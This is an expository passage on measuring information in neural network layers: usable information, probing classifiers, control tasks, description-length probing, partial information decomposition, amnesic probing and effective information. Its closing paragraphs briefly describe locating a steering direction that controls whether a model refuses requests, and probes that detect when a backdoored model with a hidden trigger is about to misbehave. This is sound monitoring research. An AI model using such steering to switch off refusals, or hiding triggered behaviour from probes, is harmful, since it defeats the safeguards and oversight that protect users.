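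Even this last result would not show that the layer has lost information, because the directions with small shares may hold differences that later layers amplify and use. To claim that a layer has lost specific information, such as the identity of the current word, an analyst has to test whether a suitable predictor can still recover it.

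## From information present to behaviour explained

A layer can hold information about the label that the rest of the network never uses. Mutual information doesn't distinguish this case from one in which the information determines the output, because it measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could work out about the label from the activations. The later layers compute one fixed function of those activations, and that function may use very little of the information.

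### An encrypted label

By the data processing inequality, the raw input has at least as much information about the label as any layer does. In an image classifier, the pixels therefore rank first by mutual information with the label and the last hidden layer ranks last, even though a simple linear rule can often read the class from that layer but not from the pixels. Training has made the information easier to extract without adding any.

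Encryption is the extreme case of information that is hard to extract. Suppose a layer of 128 binary neurons joins a one-bit label to 127 other bits of the input and encrypts the result with a fixed key. Anyone with the key can recover the label, so I(T;Y) equals H(Y), its highest possible value. But the activations look random until they are decrypted, so unless the later layers decrypt them, the network can predict the label no better than chance.

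Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that a unique number assigned to each sentence has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's hidden states do, even though the hidden states are far more useful.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed measuring only what a limited observer can extract. The analyst chooses a class V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor f turns an activation vector t into probabilities for the labels, and the remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that the class can reach:

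H_V(Y|T) = lowest average of log₂(1/f(y|t)) for any f in V

Usable information is the reduction from H_V(Y), the lowest loss without access to T:

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

If V contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues require V to include predictors that ignore T, so V-information is never negative. The arrow in the notation shows that direction matters, since Y may be easy to predict from T while T is hard to predict from Y.

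In the earlier example, four inputs sit at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line. Suppose V is the set of logistic classifiers, which convert a weighted sum into a probability. If the label separates low from high, usable information is 1 bit. If it separates odd from even, the best logistic classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.80 at the two outer positions and 0.39 at the two inner ones. Usable information is then 0.15 bits, although mutual information is still 1 bit.

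Now pass the position x through a layer of three ReLU neurons that compute x, ReLU(x − 2) and ReLU(x − 3). The weighted sum

x − 2·ReLU(x − 2) + 2·ReLU(x − 3)

equals 1 at the odd positions and 2 at the even ones, so a logistic classifier can separate them completely. The layer has raised usable information from 0.15 bits to 1 bit and left mutual information unchanged.

Xu and colleagues describe such a rise as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that there is no contradiction, because the processing makes existing information more usable without creating new information.

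Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues proved an error bound that typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, and that depends on how rich the class V is rather than on how many states the layer can take. But the amount of usable information also depends on V, so a low value for linear classifiers doesn't show that a nonlinear layer would fail to use the information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by treating usable information as a property of the representation and the predictor together.

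When Y is the label the network predicts, a natural choice of V is a class that includes the network's remaining layers. Usable information is then at least H(Y) minus the network's average log loss, because those layers are one of the predictors in V. For other properties, such as a word's grammatical role, the network has no output to score, so researchers train their own predictor.

### Probing classifiers

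A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from a layer's activations while the network stays fixed. Hewitt and colleagues showed that a probe scored by its log loss estimates usable information, with V as the class of probes. They were answering Pimentel and colleagues, who had treated probing as an estimate of mutual information. Hewitt and colleagues concluded that mutual information was the wrong target. It makes probing seem pointless, since no layer can have more information than the sentence itself.

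Researchers tested linear probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with a layer of fixed word vectors followed by two context layers, which take the surrounding words into account. Compared with the word vectors, the first context layer had 0.20 bits more usable information about a word's part of speech and 0.99 bits more about its grammatical relation to other words. The second had 0.16 and 0.81 bits more, so usable information rose and then fell with depth. Part of the rise is also a gain in mutual information, because the context layers add information from neighbouring words to each word's vector.

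Some of the fall came from information already in the word vectors. To exclude it, Hewitt and colleagues gave one probe both the word vector and the layer's activations, then subtracted the score of a probe given only the word vector. This reduced the gap between the two context layers from 0.04 to 0.02 bits for part of speech and from 0.18 to 0.13 bits for grammatical relations.

### Control tasks and description length

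A powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the layer has made accessible. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. The paper defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

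On ELMo's first context layer, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons got 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the second was much better at memorising random ones. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones, also changed which layer looked better. With linear probes, the first context layer had higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second context layer had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0).

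*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. The objection has merit because a random tag depends only on the word, so a layer that identifies the word also contains the tag. On the random-tag test, the paper's own prompt-based probe was the least selective of those compared, but another of its tests suggested the opposite.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a first small block of labels with a code that treats all labels as equally likely. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next, larger block, and so on. If K is the number of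 possible labels and n₁ the size of the first block, the total is

n₁ log₂ K + sum over later labels of log₂(1/p(y|t)) bits

where p comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. The total is short when the probe learns the rule from few examples. A second version of the method sends the probe's weights explicitly and charges for them, and the two versions gave similar results.

Voita and Titov applied this to about 950,000 words, using a probe with two hidden layers. A code that treats the 45 tags as equally likely would need about 5,100 kilobits.

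| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags, kilobits | Code length, random tags, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First context layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second context layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

The word vectors seem to encode random tags better than real ones when judged by accuracy alone. The ranking reverses when judged by description length, because the probe needs many more examples to memorise arbitrary tags than to learn a regular pattern. Using description length therefore reduces the need to tune the probe by hand, though the analyst still has to choose a family of probes.

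### What single-neuron measures miss

Suppose A and B are independent neurons, each equally likely to output 0 or 1, and the label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Knowing the output of only one neuron doesn't help predict the label, so each neuron alone carries 0 bits about it. The two outputs together determine the label, so the pair carries 1 bit. A linear probe given both neurons would still extract 0 bits.

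Adding single-neuron values can also overstate the pair's information. If A and B both equal the label, each carries 1 bit, and so does the pair, but the sum is 2 bits. In general, the pair's information minus the two single-neuron values equals synergy (information available only from both neurons together) minus redundancy (information available from either neuron alone).

Mutual information cannot separate redundancy from synergy. Suppose the label consists of two independent fair bits and each neuron carries a different one. Each neuron then has 1 bit of information about the label, and the pair has 2. Now suppose instead that both neurons carry the first label bit, and each also carries an independent fair bit of its own. The second label bit is the exclusive-or of these two extra bits. Each neuron still has 1 bit of information about the label and the pair still has 2, but this pair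 has 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, while the first pair has neither.

### Partial information decomposition

Williams and Beer introduced partial information decomposition in 2010 to measure these contributions separately. For two neurons, it splits the information into four amounts, called atoms: redundancy, synergy, and the unique information of each neuron. Sums of these atoms must equal the three known mutual information values, which gives three equations for four unknowns. Researchers therefore have to define one of the atoms, usually redundancy, and they have proposed many definitions.

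Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, applied the decomposition to networks with coarsely rounded activations. They calculated representational complexity, the average number of neurons one must observe together to obtain a piece of label information. It is 1 for the copied label and 2 for the exclusive-or. In networks trained on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, it fell from layer to layer and over training. Later layers thus made label information available from smaller groups of neurons, which the information plane cannot show. The calculation is practical only for small layers, because the decomposition has 7,579 atoms for five neurons and over 7.8 million for six. For larger layers, they sampled or grouped the neurons.

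Researchers disagree about which rules a decomposition should obey, and Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved that three attractive ones conflict:

- No atom is negative.
- Redundant information about a two-part target equals the redundant information about the first part plus that about the second part for someone who knows the first (the chain rule).
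- Relabelling or reordering the target changes nothing.

The proof uses the exclusive-or of A and B, called E. The information A and B share about the pair (A, E) is the sum of what they share about A and what they share about E once A is known. They share nothing about A, because B is independent of A. Once A is known, observing A adds nothing about E, so they share nothing about E either, and the total is 0 bits.

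If we start with E instead, the first term is 0, because neither neuron alone carries any information about E. Once E is known, neuron A still gives the value of A, and neuron B now gives it too, because A is the exclusive-or of B and E. Each neuron provides the whole bit, so they share 1 bit. The pairs (A, E) and (E, A) contain the same information, but the chain rule gives 0 bits when we start with A and 1 bit when we start with E.

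A definition can satisfy any two of the three rules, but not all three. The one that Ehrlich and colleagues used obeys the chain rule and is unaffected by relabelling, so some of its atoms can be negative, which makes an average number of neurons harder to interpret. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) adds that, with three or more sources, non-negative atoms are also incompatible with a similar chain rule for someone who already knows one of the sources. Analysts can still compare layers using one fixed definition, but a figure for a layer's synergy in bits means little unless they name the definition.

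### What an intervention adds

All these measures describe the relation between activations and labels. Intervening means changing the activations and recording what happens to the output. Ranking neurons by their information can give the opposite order to ranking them by their effect on the output. In the exclusive-or example, A alone carries 0 bits about the label, but if a later neuron computes the label from A and B, setting A to 0 makes the output wrong half the time. Suppose instead that A and B are copies of each other, each carrying the full bit, and the later neuron outputs 1 when either is 1. Setting A to 0 then changes nothing.

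In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) compared each neuron's information about the class with its importance in trained image classifiers. They reduced each neuron's activation to two values, estimated its information about the class, and ranked the neurons by that estimate. They then set growing numbers of neurons to zero, starting from the bottom or the top of the ranking. When they ranked all the neurons of a ReLU network for handwritten digits together, a neuron's information had little or even negative correlation with its importance, and removing the least informative neurons did more damage than removing neurons at random. Within a single layer of the ReLU networks, the correlation was positive.

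The two results are compatible because single neurons tended to carry more class information in later layers. Ranking neurons across the whole network by this information therefore puts many early ones near the bottom, and removing them together can disable a layer that all later layers depend on. Amjad and colleagues advise against comparing the values across layers. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) had already found that a neuron's class selectivity, or how much more it responds to one class than to the others, was a poor guide to the effect of removing it, with similar results for mutual information.

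### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked whether BERT uses the grammatical properties that probes can read from it. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions that the probe relied on, trained another probe on the remainder, and continued until no linear probe could beat the most common label. For a single direction w, the removal changes the hidden state h to

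h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w

They then passed the altered hidden states to BERT's output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Before the removal, its accuracy was about 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
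| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is present but unused. A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. The result for grammatical relations is less clear, because removing that information took out nearly all of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing the same number of random dimensions reduced accuracy almost as much.

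Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with a property's importance (p = 0.87). This evidence is weak because they tested only six properties, whose probe accuracies aren't comparable. Always giving the most common answer scores 86% for names but 11% for grammatical relations. Subtracting these baselines from the probe accuracies raises the rank correlation with the fall in word accuracy to 0.77, but with only six properties, even that can't be distinguished from chance.

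Whether a property matters also depends on the task. In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When that word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

The removal method has its own errors. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original method with two more precise ones. In two of three cases, removing random directions hurt the model more than removing the property with the original method, so those results provided no evidence that the model used the property. This did not happen with either newer method.

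More recent studies have found mismatches between what probes can decode and what affects a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but replacing those vectors with ones from another image did not affect the answer. In middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. Those middle-layer vectors may have carried an intermediate result that the probes were not trained to find. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) used linear methods to recover category relations from four language models, but in Qwen3 14B, changing the directions these methods found often had only a weak effect on the predicted word.

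### Effective information

Probing studies use information to describe the activations and then intervene separately. Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, put the intervention inside the measure. They disconnect a layer L₁ from its normal input, set each of its neurons independently to random values spread evenly over its range, and measure how much information the next layer, L₂, carries about those values:

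EI = I(L₁;L₂) when L₁ is random

This quantity is called effective information. Because the random values come from the experimenter, any information that reaches L₂ must have passed through the connections. The result also doesn't depend on a dataset, unlike a point on the information plane.

When one sigmoid neuron feeds another, effective information rises with the weight between them, peaks at a weight of about 2.7, and then falls. The binned information of a single tanh neuron rises and falls in a similar way. Mattsson and colleagues define a layer's sensitivity as the total information its connections would transmit if each acted alone. Degeneracy is sensitivity minus effective information, which is the information lost because connections to the same neuron interfere with each other. They plot sensitivity and degeneracy against each other in what they call the causal plane.

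A related measure takes the joint information when all of L₁ is random at once and subtracts the sum of the information between individual pairs of neurons. It gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit of joint effect for an exclusive-or, and 1 − 2 = −1 bit for one neuron copied to two others. It therefore combines synergy and redundancy in a single number, as ordinary mutual information does.

Mattsson and colleagues tracked these measures while training networks to classify iris flowers and handwritten digits. Effective information changed most when the training error fell fastest and was generally flat once the networks began to overfit. The digit network trained equally well with redundant hidden layers added, and those layers barely moved on the causal plane.

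These networks were tiny, with digit images of only 5 by 5 pixels and hidden layers of six neurons, yet each value still required 10 million random samples. Activations are continuous, so they must also be divided into bins, and the result depends on the number of bins. Most of the random activations may never occur when the network processes real inputs. Effective information therefore measures what a connection could transmit, while amnesic probing tests what the model needs for a particular task.

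### Description or guidance

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms that produce a network's behaviour. Under their definition, probing alone generally doesn't count as mechanistic interpretability. They accept it as evidence that a property is present, as a way to compare layers and as a source of hypotheses. They reject it as evidence that the model uses the property, and reject low probe accuracy as proof that the property is absent. They recommend reporting control tasks, using the simplest adequate probe and repeating the analysis with other random seeds and data splits.

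Researchers can test a hypothesis from a probe by intervening on the network's hidden states. They can remove the information the probe found, which tests whether the model's performance depends on it. In activation patching, they copy part of a hidden state from one input into the processing of another, which tests whether that part is enough to shift the output. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the hidden states. None of these tests is conclusive on its own. If performance survives a removal, the network may have a second copy of the information, as in the example with two identical neurons. Steering can change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

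Information measures may help guide this work, even if they cannot replace it. One proposed use is finding redundant layers. Mattsson and colleagues report an encouraging result, but they already knew which layers were redundant because they had added them. That evidence is not enough to justify deleting a layer from a large model without checking the model's performance afterwards.

Setting limits on decoding is a stronger use of information measures, because the limits follow from theorems. For instance, no decoder can separate more than four classes using a layer of two binary neurons. Fano's inequality similarly limits accuracy when the amount of information about the label is known. These limits require the true mutual information or an upper bound on it. In an ordinary network with continuous activations, the true value is usually too high to rule anything out. A failed probe shows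 only that one class of predictors failed.

Probes can also narrow the search for a place to intervene. Barez and colleagues describe this kind of localisation as a standard first step before steering a model or editing a fact in it. Researchers usually make the final choice by testing the interventions themselves. For example, to find a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request, researchers tried directions from many layers and token positions and chose the one that worked best.

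Showing that information is present can be enough for monitoring, because a monitor needs only a signal that reliably accompanies a behaviour, whether or not the signal causes it. The survey describes linear probes that detected when a language model with a hidden trigger was about to misbehave. The probes scored above 99% at separating triggered from normal inputs, where 50% is chance, although the researchers had built them without using the trigger or the harmful behaviour. To prevent the behaviour by changing the activations, researchers also have to show that the change works.
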